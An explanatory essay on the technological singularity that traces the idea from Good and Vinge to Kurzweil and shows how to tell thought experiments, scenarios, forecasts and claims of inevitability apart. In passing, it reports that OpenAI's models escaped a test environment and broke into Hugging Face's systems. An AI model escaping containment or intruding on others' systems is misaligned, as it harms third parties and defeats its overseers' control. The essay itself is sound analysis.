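# Singularity claims about AI: how to tell scenario analysis from predictions of inevitability

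## What the technological singularity is and who believes in it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven progress is too fast for humans to predict or control. In the usual account, it happens because artificial intelligence (AI) becomes good enough at AI research to take it over. AI systems then develop their own, more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If each generation designs a better one, and does so faster than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion. This is expected to produce superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

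Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related but less demanding concept. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) use the term in *Making AI Inevitable* for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. A person can expect AGI within a few years without expecting a singularity, because the machines might stay near human ability or improve only slowly after reaching it.

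The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics. In astrophysics, it is a theoretical point where gravity is so strong that spacetime breaks down and the usual equations stop making sense. Telling the Future, a newsletter on forecasting, compares it to dividing by zero. By analogy, a technological singularity is a point past which current methods of predicting the future would no longer work.

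People make several kinds of statement about the singularity, often in nearly the same words. A thought experiment is an imagined case used to test a concept or an inference, and a scenario is a coherent account of one way events could go under stated assumptions. Neither is a claim that the events will occur. A forecast is a prediction with a probability and a date, which can be checked against what happens. A claim of inevitability means that an outcome will occur whatever people do. Fatalism is the view that action is pointless because the outcome is fixed. Someone can think the singularity is inevitable without being a fatalist if, for instance, they think people can still influence how it goes.

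### From Good to Kurzweil

The idea of runaway progress is older than the computer. Fisher and Severini trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 modeled a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling of coal extraction. He later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. The mathematician John von Neumann introduced the word "singularity". In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race".

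The idea of machines that design machines came from the statistician I. J. Good; neither man had it in mind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would do it better than its makers and could produce a successor superior to itself. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. An online collection, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, gives the definition without that proviso,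 which makes Good sound more carefree than he was.

Good defined his machine as better than people at every intellectual activity, so it follows that it would be better at designing machines. He also treated it as obvious that the improvement would continue until it became an explosion, but that doesn't follow from the definition.

He also forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He wanted this to happen, and he opened his abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. Most of the paper develops a theory of how assemblies of brain cells might produce thought, from which he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to speculate about later machines because ultraintelligent machines would design them, and he could not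 guess on what principles.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, made this last point the centre of his account. In his own list of essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he described a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The text that people still cite is a paper that he wrote for a NASA symposium ten years later. There, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He named four ways to get there:

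- computers that "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent;
- large networks, together with their users, that do the same;
- interfaces between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge saw AI as only one route to superhuman intellect, and he thought that amplifying human intelligence might well be easier. He considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. He thought von Neumann was talking about ordinary progress, which, however fast, would in Vinge's view bring only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

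Vinge believed that if the singularity can happen, it will. The condition in that sentence was a real one for him. He granted that the critics of machine intelligence might be right, or that single neurons might compute far more than most people assumed. Computers in 1993 would then have been as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) short of the brain, and hardware progress would level off with nothing ever waking up. In 2007 he gave a talk under the title *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

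The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to general readers with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its first chapter, available as The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), he defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He wrote that growth rates would remain mathematically finite but become so extreme that they would appear "to rupture the fabric of human history", at least to people who had not enhanced themselves. He expected the singularity before the middle of the century and derived it from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his thesis that evolution naturally speeds up and that technology continues it.

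Kurzweil and Vinge also disagree about what happens to humans. Vinge's singularity ends the human era, possibly through physical extinction. Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines, leaving no distinction between the two but a world that is "still human". Readers who see "singularity" in the press cannot tell from the word alone which future the speaker expects.

### Three meanings of one word

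In a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, distinguished three schools of thought that had been confused under the name "singularity". Each has a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil |
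| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology; technology that improves intelligence closes the loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future that differs in kind from the past | Predicting a superhuman mind takes an equally good mind, so the future beyond it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |

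Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps growing only if each step triggers more than one further step on average. If each AI improvement triggers an average of 0.9 others, the chain dies out after about ten improvements in all. If the average is only slightly higher, at 1.1, the chain keeps growing, and the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements. This arithmetic doesn't establish whether the average for AI research is above or below one.

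The core claims support each other, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's Law, the long-running exponential improvement of microchips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This is a detailed prediction about a world that would be unpredictable if there were an event horizon, so Kurzweil's dates and Vinge's event horizon can't both be right in their strong forms. The prediction also assumes that progress stays on its old curve, whereas in an intelligence explosion it should become much faster, because minds that work at the speed of transistors have replaced minds that work at the speed of neurons.

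The three meanings also call for different evidence. Long-run data on technology are relevant to accelerating change. Testing for an intelligence explosion requires observing whether AI systems that help with AI research make the next systems arrive sooner, and by how much. The event horizon is mostly a claim about what people can know, and hardly any measurement of present systems could confirm or refute it. Advocates make a mistake when they give evidence for one meaning and conclude another, and critics make the same mistake when they think a flattening hardware curve refutes Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

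Three conceptions may be too few, since Fisher and Severini cite a 2013 overview by Anders Sandberg that lists nine overlapping ones. Yudkowsky himself mockingly added a fourth, "apocalyptism", for people who miss the actual theses and hear only that some nerds expect something enormous to happen.

### Believers and sceptics

Fisher and Severini first ask whether AI will transform society at all, a question that precedes the debate over whether it will help or harm. They call people who think it will "transformationalists" and the others, a more varied group, sceptics. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing. These labels refer to epistemic risk, roughly how far a person will go beyond the evidence, and not to how large a change they expect.

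Strong transformationalists hold that radical change is inevitable. Fisher and Severini count Vinge, Kurzweil, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman among them. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI. They read his book *The Coming Wave* (2023) as arguing that technology has an autonomous logic of development, which makes exponential growth certain. This is close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. But they find his position unclear, because he sometimes treats such growth as a property of technology itself and sometimes explains it by demand, falling costs and the incentives of company heads.

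Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think the change is likely but not inevitable. Bostrom held that the outcome depends on whether present trends in technology continue and whether superintelligence is technically feasible. He considered both probable but neither guaranteed.

Fisher and Severini suspect that the weak position depends on the strong one more than its supporters admit. Bostrom relied on surveys of experts for his timing, and they point out that the more recent survey had a response rate of 31% and drew about 68% of its respondents from conferences the pollsters ran themselves. People who attend such conferences may well have absorbed Kurzweil's way of thinking. This worry about selection is fair, but Fisher and Severini do not show that a broader sample would have answered differently.

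Weak sceptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the model. Theodore Modis, whose early data on complexity Kurzweil used, has long argued that anything under competitive pressure meets natural limits and so follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. On this view, Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the flattening will take.

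The philosopher Margaret Boden, a strong sceptic, doubts that anyone can usefully predict technology over the long term while so many obstacles stand between present AI and anything like AGI. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whose position Fisher and Severini place near hers, limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

This last group includes two different kinds of skeptic. Fisher and Severini also put the philosopher John Searle in it, because he thinks intelligence is a product of biology, which would make an intelligent machine impossible. Boden doubts that the future of AI can be forecast, whereas Searle's argument, if it succeeds, rules out a singularity altogether. The claim that a singularity can never happen is as sweeping as the claim that it must, and needs as much support. The claim that nobody can know is a reason to doubt confident denials as much as confident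 predictions.

According to Fisher and Severini, the camps disagree on three questions, none of which could be answered by knowing more about present AI.

They ask whether intelligence without biology is possible, and whether we could recognise it. Good's definition avoids part of this difficulty because it concerns only what a machine can do, not whether it understands.

Fisher and Severini ask how long a period predictions about technology can sensibly cover. Kurzweil's curve begins at the Big Bang, while Acemoglu looks only a decade ahead. There is no agreed method for studying very long-run history, which Fisher and Severini blame partly on the humanities and social sciences for mostly ignoring the subject.

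They also ask what shape technological progress will take. Their answer depends on how fast innovations arrive compared with bottlenecks, which are inputs or steps that people cannot speed up and that therefore limit the whole process. If bottlenecks grow faster than the innovations that get around them, the world stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, each innovation makes the next one easier, which leads to the singularity.

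This third disagreement is probably more technical than they suggest. They cite economists who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which is evidence on this point, though not proof. Their warning about the burden of proof also fits some believers better than others. They write that a transformationalist must defend non-biological intelligence, a historical process that stays much the same over the long term, and continued exponential progress, and that a strong transformationalist must be certain of all three. Kurzweil does need all of this, but someone who uses the trend of the last five years to forecast a particular capability three years ahead needs much less.

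Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raise a different kind of doubt in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). According to dkalish's summary in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, their view centres on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions. Electricity and the internet took decades to change the economy because companies had to reorganise their work around them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They reject a "fast takeoff", in which superintelligence arrives within the next few years, but do not necessarily rule out superintelligence itself. They also deny that a more capable system is automatically more powerful, since institutions, incentives and rules determine who uses it, for what and within what limits.

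In May 2025, Kapoor defended this view against Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a superhuman AI programmer appears in March 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slow scenario was plausible but thought the fast one much more likely. Both agreed that AGI would not come overnight. Of Fisher and Severini's groups, the normal-technology view is closest to the weak sceptics, but it concerns how quickly society adopts AI. Evidence that models are improving quickly therefore does not refute it, nor does slow adoption refute Lifland's view.

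### The claims of 2026

In 2026 several heads of AI companies said the singularity was already happening. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes Altman as saying "We're now, like, in the singularity" in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July. He said that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch without being serious, and that he expected it to be hugely positive for the world. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

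Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, had already made the same announcement, though accounts of the date differ. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* puts it in January, while The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* dates it to a few weeks before Altman's. In May, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, spoke more cautiously of the "foothills of the singularity". According to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, he estimated that AI could have a hundred times the impact of the Industrial Revolution.

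The headlines make Altman's meaning seem clearer than it is. Journalists had to supply their own definitions of the singularity, and these differed. ABC News described it as a threshold at which AI can improve itself. IBTimes UK also required AI to surpass human intelligence and improve faster than people can predict or control. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) mentioned only progress that people cannot reliably predict or control.

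Altman's usage seems looser than any of these. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he had argued that humanity was already past the "event horizon" and that the transformation would come gradually, as AI took on more research, coding and scientific work. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, likewise noted that Altman's singularity is not the sudden, uncontrolled break of science fiction. Khaleej Times cautioned that the remark did not confirm that OpenAI had built AGI or a system that can improve itself without end. If so, Altman announced a singularity without the superhuman intellect that Vinge considered essential. He used a phrase from Vinge's school for a process described by the school of accelerating change.

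Rejections of the singularity vary too. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of AI gaining consciousness as speculative and "made up". Neither Good's definition nor any of Yudkowsky's three meanings involves consciousness, so Huang was partly rejecting a claim that people who believe in the singularity need not make.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the executives "has actually defined what they mean". He tried several definitions himself and, The Week reports, concluded that we have not reached the singularity under any of them. He argued that there is no age of abundance, that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI have quietly rehired people, and that technological growth has not escaped human control, because we could still switch the systems off and it is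 mainly greed that stops us. These are fair objections if the singularity means abundance or loss of control, but they don't apply to Altman's gradual version, in which people could keep their jobs and the ability to switch AI off for some time. Marcus doubts that later generations will ever call a single moment the singularity, and if there is one, he does not expect it this decade.

Bostrom, whom The Week also quotes, thought that people might be unable to tell whether they had entered the singularity, just as someone who falls into a black hole crosses its event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe forever, while everything nearby looks the same as before. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in present AI, but also a large gap, because the systems do not keep learning from their work. He compared using one to having a brilliant recruit for whom it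 is "always their first day at the job".

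## Telling a thought experiment, a scenario, a forecast and a claim of inevitability apart

The dispute over whether the singularity has already begun is largely about definitions. With statements about the future, the first step is to find out what kind of statement they are, because an objection that would be fatal to a forecast may not touch a scenario at all. Four questions usually settle it:

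1. Does the writer assert the starting assumption, or only suppose it?
2. Does the writer give a probability and a date?
3. What observation would count against the statement?
4. Could anyone's choice change the outcome?

The specimens in the table are invented, and all of them concern machines that take over AI research.

| Kind | Starting assumption | Probability and date | What would count against it | Can choices change the outcome? | Specimen |
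|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | Supposed | Neither | A flaw in the reasoning | The question does not arise | "Suppose a machine could design a better machine. Could the second one do the same?" |
| Scenario | Supposed | Often a date, no probability | A step that could not follow from the one before, or a starting assumption that has already failed | Usually, at particular points in the story | "In 2029 AI systems take over AI research, and a new model arrives every week." |
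| Forecast | Asserted, with a stated degree of confidence | Both | The event itself, or its absence by the date | Yes; the forecaster has to guess what people will choose | "There is a 20% chance that AI systems will do all AI research by the end of 2030." |
| Claim of inevitability | Asserted | Certainty, often with no date | Very little, if there is no date | No | "Machines will one day improve themselves beyond our control, whatever governments do." |

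A forecast of 20% isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen, since the forecaster gave it an 80% chance of not happening. Judging the forecaster's skill requires many forecasts. Someone who makes an undated claim of inevitability can always reply "not yet". The claim that machines will never improve themselves in this way is also a claim of inevitability, though a single event could refute it.

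Tone is a poor guide to whether a text claims that an outcome is inevitable. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed out that the utopian and dystopian visions of AI share "a sense of inevitability", so an optimistic text may leave people as little to decide as a pessimistic one.

Asking the questions sentence by sentence works best, because few texts are all of one kind. Vinge began the abstract of his 1993 paper with a forecast that has a date but no probability: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." His next sentence, that the human era will end shortly afterwards, gives neither a date nor a probability. He then asked whether such progress is avoidable and, if it isn't, whether people can guide events so that they survive. He answered that progress would continue even if every government understood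 the threat and was in deadly fear of it, in a passage that *Deep Dive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes with approval. This answer claims that the technology's arrival is inevitable but leaves open how people will fare. *AI 2027* is also mixed, because Lifland defends his scenario as the more likely course of events.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the Government Office for Science, offers British policymakers five futures, ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". In "Take-Off", AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office states that the scenarios are not predictions, and it declined to estimate their likelihood. But in the foreword Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes that it is clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030, and the first key finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. Both statements are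 forecasts without probabilities, and the disclaimer about the scenarios doesn't cover them.

### What thought experiments and scenarios are for

The best-known thought experiment in ethics is the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) writes in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that it isn't meant to describe a real problem or to have a right answer. The person at the switch has perfect knowledge and only a few options, and philosophers use the case to examine questions such as the difference between doing harm and allowing it. But journalists took it for a problem that self-driving cars would have to solve, and Müller doubts that any car will ever have to. Good's ultraintelligent machine can mislead people in the same way. He defined such a machine and asked what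 would follow if it existed. No measurement of present AI bears on that inference, though many bear on whether anyone will build the machine.

Scenarios have more practical uses. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US military, used them to study a kind of war that nobody had experienced. His best-known book, *On Thermonuclear War*, follows hypothetical nuclear wars through to the casualties and the lives of the survivors who would have to rebuild. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, his detractors saw him as a cynical cold warrior.

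In Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn described scenarios as attempts to set out in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Analysts who write one have to work out details that they could skip in an abstract discussion, and so they find the points where the outcome depends on somebody's choice. Kahn also recommended them for countering "carry-over" thinking, the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present, and as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. He admitted that scenarios may be of little or no help with the possibilities they leave out.

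Some critics said that scenarios could be dangerously unrealistic. Kahn replied that analysts do not use them to predict, and that nobody can be certain what will not happen. He thought people should criticise particular scenarios rather than the method. His defence is fair but easy to abuse, because a writer can present a story as likely and then call it a mere scenario when somebody objects.

DeWeerd (1967), in *Political-Military Scenarios*, described RAND's scenarios as a context for defence decisions and contingency plans, and as background for war games. Digby, Millot and Schwabe (1988), in RAND's *How Nuclear War Might Start*, imagined conflicts of the early twenty-first century, some of them nuclear, partly so that officials would be better prepared to avoid such situations. Such a scenario has not failed if the war never happens, but the same outcome would count against a forecast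 that gave the war a 90% chance.

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell took up scenarios because it no longer trusted its forecasts. Pierre Wack, who directed this work at Shell from 1971 to 1981, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Managers come to rely on them, and the forecasts then fail at the major shifts, when managers need them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median prediction from five prominent forecasters was 2.1% growth in the US economy in 1982, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

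By Wack's account, the first attempts were not much use. Planners in France combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, into four futures that taught managers nothing they could act on. It helped more to separate the real uncertainties from what Wack called predetermined elements, events that have already occurred but whose consequences have not yet arrived. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people far downstream at Benares can expect the effects about a week later.

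Shell's planners then studied the oil-producing countries one at a time and asked what each government would want. No country had both ample reserves and the ability to spend a great deal more oil revenue, so those with the most oil to spare had good reason to leave it in the ground. In September 1972 the planners showed top management two families of scenarios. In the first, an oil supply disruption arrived in 1975. The second described ways in which the world might avoid one, and it was there mainly to expose what the managers were already assuming. One of these scenarios needed three miracles:

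- oil companies would find very large reserves in every oil province at once;
- producing countries would happily deplete those reserves for money they could not use;
- no war, accident or surge in demand would ever call for spare capacity.

Managers who had been planning more refineries and tankers could now see how much had to go right.

The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. By that year, Wack's team treated it as certain and regarded only its timing, size and people's reactions as open. So it is only half true of his work that scenario planning in Shell's style "has never really been about predicting the future", as Harvard Business Review (2013) wrote. Wack even called the disruption inevitable, but he had evidence and named two developments that could delay it: someone could discover reserves on the scale of the Middle East's in an area that could absorb the revenue, or consuming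 countries could seize producing ones. Readers can ask anyone who calls the singularity inevitable what could delay it.

The team also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, which it considered illusions, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. These let Shell estimate how much it would regret preparing for a shock that did not come for years. Scenarios can help with decisions in this way even when nobody knows their probabilities, because a plan that does tolerably in every future may be better than one that does very well in the expected future but ruins the company in another. Wack was describing his own success years later, so his account calls for some caution, but he admitted that after the 1972 presentations no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them.

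The Government Office for Science similarly left British policy out of all five scenarios so that departments can add their own policies and see how they perform. In "Take-Off", developers neglect safety because they are racing each other, and the British government does nothing about it. The government is inactive because the office left its part blank on purpose, not because the scenario is fatalistic.

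The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four scenarios for AI progress that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, developed with advice from experts.

| Path to 2030 | AI systems in 2030 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quick at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable and dependent on human support | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off at about 500 knots after 1960 |
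| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can use a computer and correct their errors, but lack robust abilities to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's Law |
| Progress accelerates | Equivalent to human remote workers, matching or surpassing people in cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

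The analysis treats all four paths as plausible and does not rank them. The analogues don't provide a ranking either, because each path has happened to some technology. The descriptions of how each path comes about are more useful, since they suggest what to watch. Progress might stall because investment falls sharply or larger training runs stop producing worthwhile gains. It might accelerate because of algorithmic breakthroughs and growing help from AI coding assistants. The paths all diverge after 2025, so evidence is already coming in. The Government Office for Science published its own scenarios four months after the analysis and included a slowdown but no stall.

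The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also contains a forecast. In a pilot study, researchers asked forecasters how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually good records. People can argue about which group to trust and later check the estimates against what happened, which they can't do with a scenario described only as "plausible".

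### How a possibility turns into a prediction

Many writers go from "this is possible" to "this will happen eventually" without an argument. An unlikely event becomes almost certain over time only if its yearly chance doesn't shrink too quickly. An event with a constant 1% chance each year has a 63% chance of occurring within a century and a 99% chance within five centuries. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total stays below 2% however long one waits. Anyone who writes "eventually" therefore needs a reason to think the chance won't shrink that way, for example that research will continue and that no obstacle will prove permanent.

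A single word can change what is being claimed. Vinge wrote that the singularity will happen if it can, but *Deep Dive* reports him as writing that it will happen if it will, which is true whether or not the singularity happens.

Nick Bostrom suggested that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap, in which case a lone programmer in a basement could set off the intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants that this is possible but objects that Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely, and that it takes evidence to get from "bare possibility to scientific plausibility". Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of concluding that a singularity won't happen because nobody has shown that it is likely. Thorstad comes close to this when he writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should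 be uncontroversial". His argument, however, is that the hypothesis's defenders carry a heavy burden of proof and have not met it. That supports a low probability, and he accepts that his reasons do not make a singularity physically impossible.

People can also repeat a conditional statement without its condition. Good wrote that, given an ultraintelligent machine, there "would then" be an intelligence explosion. Anyone who repeats this as "there will be an intelligence explosion" has added the assumption that someone will build the machine. Scenarios are especially easy to misquote this way because they are written as plain statements. "In 2030, AI systems are comparable to human-level remote workers" comes from the OECD's fastest path, but in a headline it would look like a finding.

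The pilot study of forecasters shows how much a condition can change a forecast. When researchers asked forecasters to assume that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the estimated probability of six years of progress in two rose to 18%. This was presumably the superforecasters' estimate, since the specialists had started at 20%. Reporting the 18% without its condition would more than double the probability the superforecasters gave.

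A long list of scenarios can hide a shared assumption. In *Technological Singularity*, Harillo Pla (2026) carefully says "if" and calls his reasoning speculative and not yet open to empirical testing. He discusses twelve futures collected by the physicist Max Tegmark, including a libertarian utopia, a benevolent AI dictator and an AI that keeps people as if in a zoo, and he proposes intermediate cases between them. By his account, only two of the twelve, human self-destruction and a return to simpler technology, leave out the singularity. The other ten describe what might happen after it, so comparing the scenarios does not show whether a singularity will occur.

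The third mistake is to treat detail as evidence. Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, because one more thing has to come true, but psychologists have found in experiments that people often judge the more detailed version more likely. Thorstad thinks something like this has happened with Bostrom's case for an intelligence explosion in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Bostrom's argument has a simple formula at its centre:

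rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving AI systems. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of improvement requires. If optimization power is high and recalcitrance stays low for long enough, the result is an intelligence explosion. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad finds three of them plausible but limited.

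One concerns brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. Building the first emulation might be very hard, but further improvements could then be easy for a while. Engineers might simplify the simulation so that it runs faster, or emulate a wider variety of people. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly. But he sees no reason to think that they would be large enough or continue long enough to produce superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns might soon set in. An emulation that became ten times faster in the first year, twice as fast again in the second and hardly any faster after that would match Bostrom's description without causing an explosion.

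Bostrom also pointed out that a system trained on a small body of text could improve by absorbing a much larger one, such as the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that bigger datasets make better systems but doubts that reading a library would suddenly create a superintelligence. He argues that humanity already has that library and that it "has only taken us so far". This reply is weaker than it looks, because no human has read the whole library, and a system that had read it all could make connections that no human reader can.

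Later events are a better test of the scenario. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers already train models on datasets nearly as large as all the high-quality text on the public internet, about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models improved greatly, but superintelligence did not suddenly appear. So the scenario was a sound description of how AI would improve, and Thorstad was right that it could not support the larger conclusion by itself.

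Thorstad also thinks faster hardware, the third case, is likely to come but unlikely to be enough. All three cases are reasons to expect that improvement will be easy at some point. Bostrom's argument depends on improvement staying easy while intelligence grows far beyond the human level, and no amount of detail about the first few steps can show that it will.

The charge depends on what Bostrom was using the cases to show. If he offered them only to show how an explosion could begin, there is little to object to, and a worked-out mechanism answers people who say they cannot imagine any route to one. But Thorstad reads him as arguing that a takeoff within minutes to years of the first human-level system is highly likely. That claim is close to a forecast, and it needs evidence about how long the easy improvements would last.

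### When an unlikely outcome deserves attention

Someone can accept all these criticisms and still want to study the singularity. Müller gives the best reason, which is that people who find the case against a singularity convincing may be wrong, and the consequences of that error could be enormous. He therefore thinks the risk is worth discussing even for someone who considers it very improbable. He reaches this conclusion even though he complains that advocates have not examined their assumptions in detail, and wonders whether the concern is just a story about fictional AI that grew out of human fears.

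People reason like this when they buy insurance. A 1% chance of losing a million pounds is an expected loss of £10,000, so it makes sense to spend £100 finding out more about the danger.

High stakes do not make an outcome more likely, so a writer who opens with "even if the chance is tiny" cannot then plan as if the event were expected. The writer also needs some reason to take this catastrophe more seriously than others. If any chance above zero were enough, the argument would justify attention to every catastrophe anyone can describe.

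The argument also doesn't show what people should do. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine early for the sake of human survival, and people who fear such a machine want to delay it for the same reason. Both sides can say that the stakes are too high to ignore, so choosing between the two policies requires estimates of how likely each danger is and how much each policy would reduce it.

Probability matters when people decide how much to spend and how soon. Thorstad's example is the windfall clause, a proposal to bind AI companies to share profits above a certain level. He thinks that if a singularity is coming, extreme profits are among the most important policy problems in the world and governments should make an enormous effort now. If AI develops more slowly, the clause is still worth having but less urgent, and other problems may reasonably come first.

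## Finding the premises that carry the argument

To estimate how likely a singularity is, people first need to know what would have to be true for it to happen. Few texts spell this out. One way to find out is to write a text's conclusion at the bottom of a page, list its stated reasons above as numbered sentences, and add the missing premises until the conclusion follows.

A post by Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, makes a good exercise. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as writing in 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving." According to the article, he thought that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, and he warned of a system "1,000 times smarter" than people. As an argument, this might read:

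1. Coming models will do AI research without people.
2. These models will build better models than people could have built.
3. The improvement will continue until some system far exceeds people in nearly every field.
4. AI companies will stay on their present course.
5. Therefore, superintelligence will arrive.

According to the article, Wang said only that models could automate research and improve themselves, so his opening sentence is stronger than his reasons for it. Readers who see only that sentence will miss that he also urged companies to leave their present course, the "default path", and to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

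Numbering the steps also makes it harder to overestimate the chance that a series of plausible claims are all true. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, this route to superintelligence has only about a 41% chance.

The premise that carries the argument is the one that the conclusion depends on and that an informed sceptic would not accept. In Wang's argument, it is the claim that the improvement will continue. A person can accept that AI will take over AI research and still expect the gains to dwindle.

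### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treated Good's argument in this way so that anyone who rejected it would have to say which step they rejected. He set a high bar for superintelligence, which had to be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
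3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon" means within decades. These long timescales make the argument much easier to defend than a forecast for the next few years.

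Chalmers had two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to build a working simulation of it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should produce it faster. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he answered 26 commentaries on his paper and gave the argument from evolution a secondary role. He did so partly because of a problem that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had examined. Even if intelligence evolves almost nowhere in the universe, the beings who wonder about it will find that it evolved where they live.

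The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers argued that they would probably use an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He pointed out that human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Beyond a certain point, simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent either. Machine learning probably qualifies, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

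### What "absent defeaters" leaves open

A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motives, since people may lose interest, governments may ban the research, or the machines may decline to build their successors.

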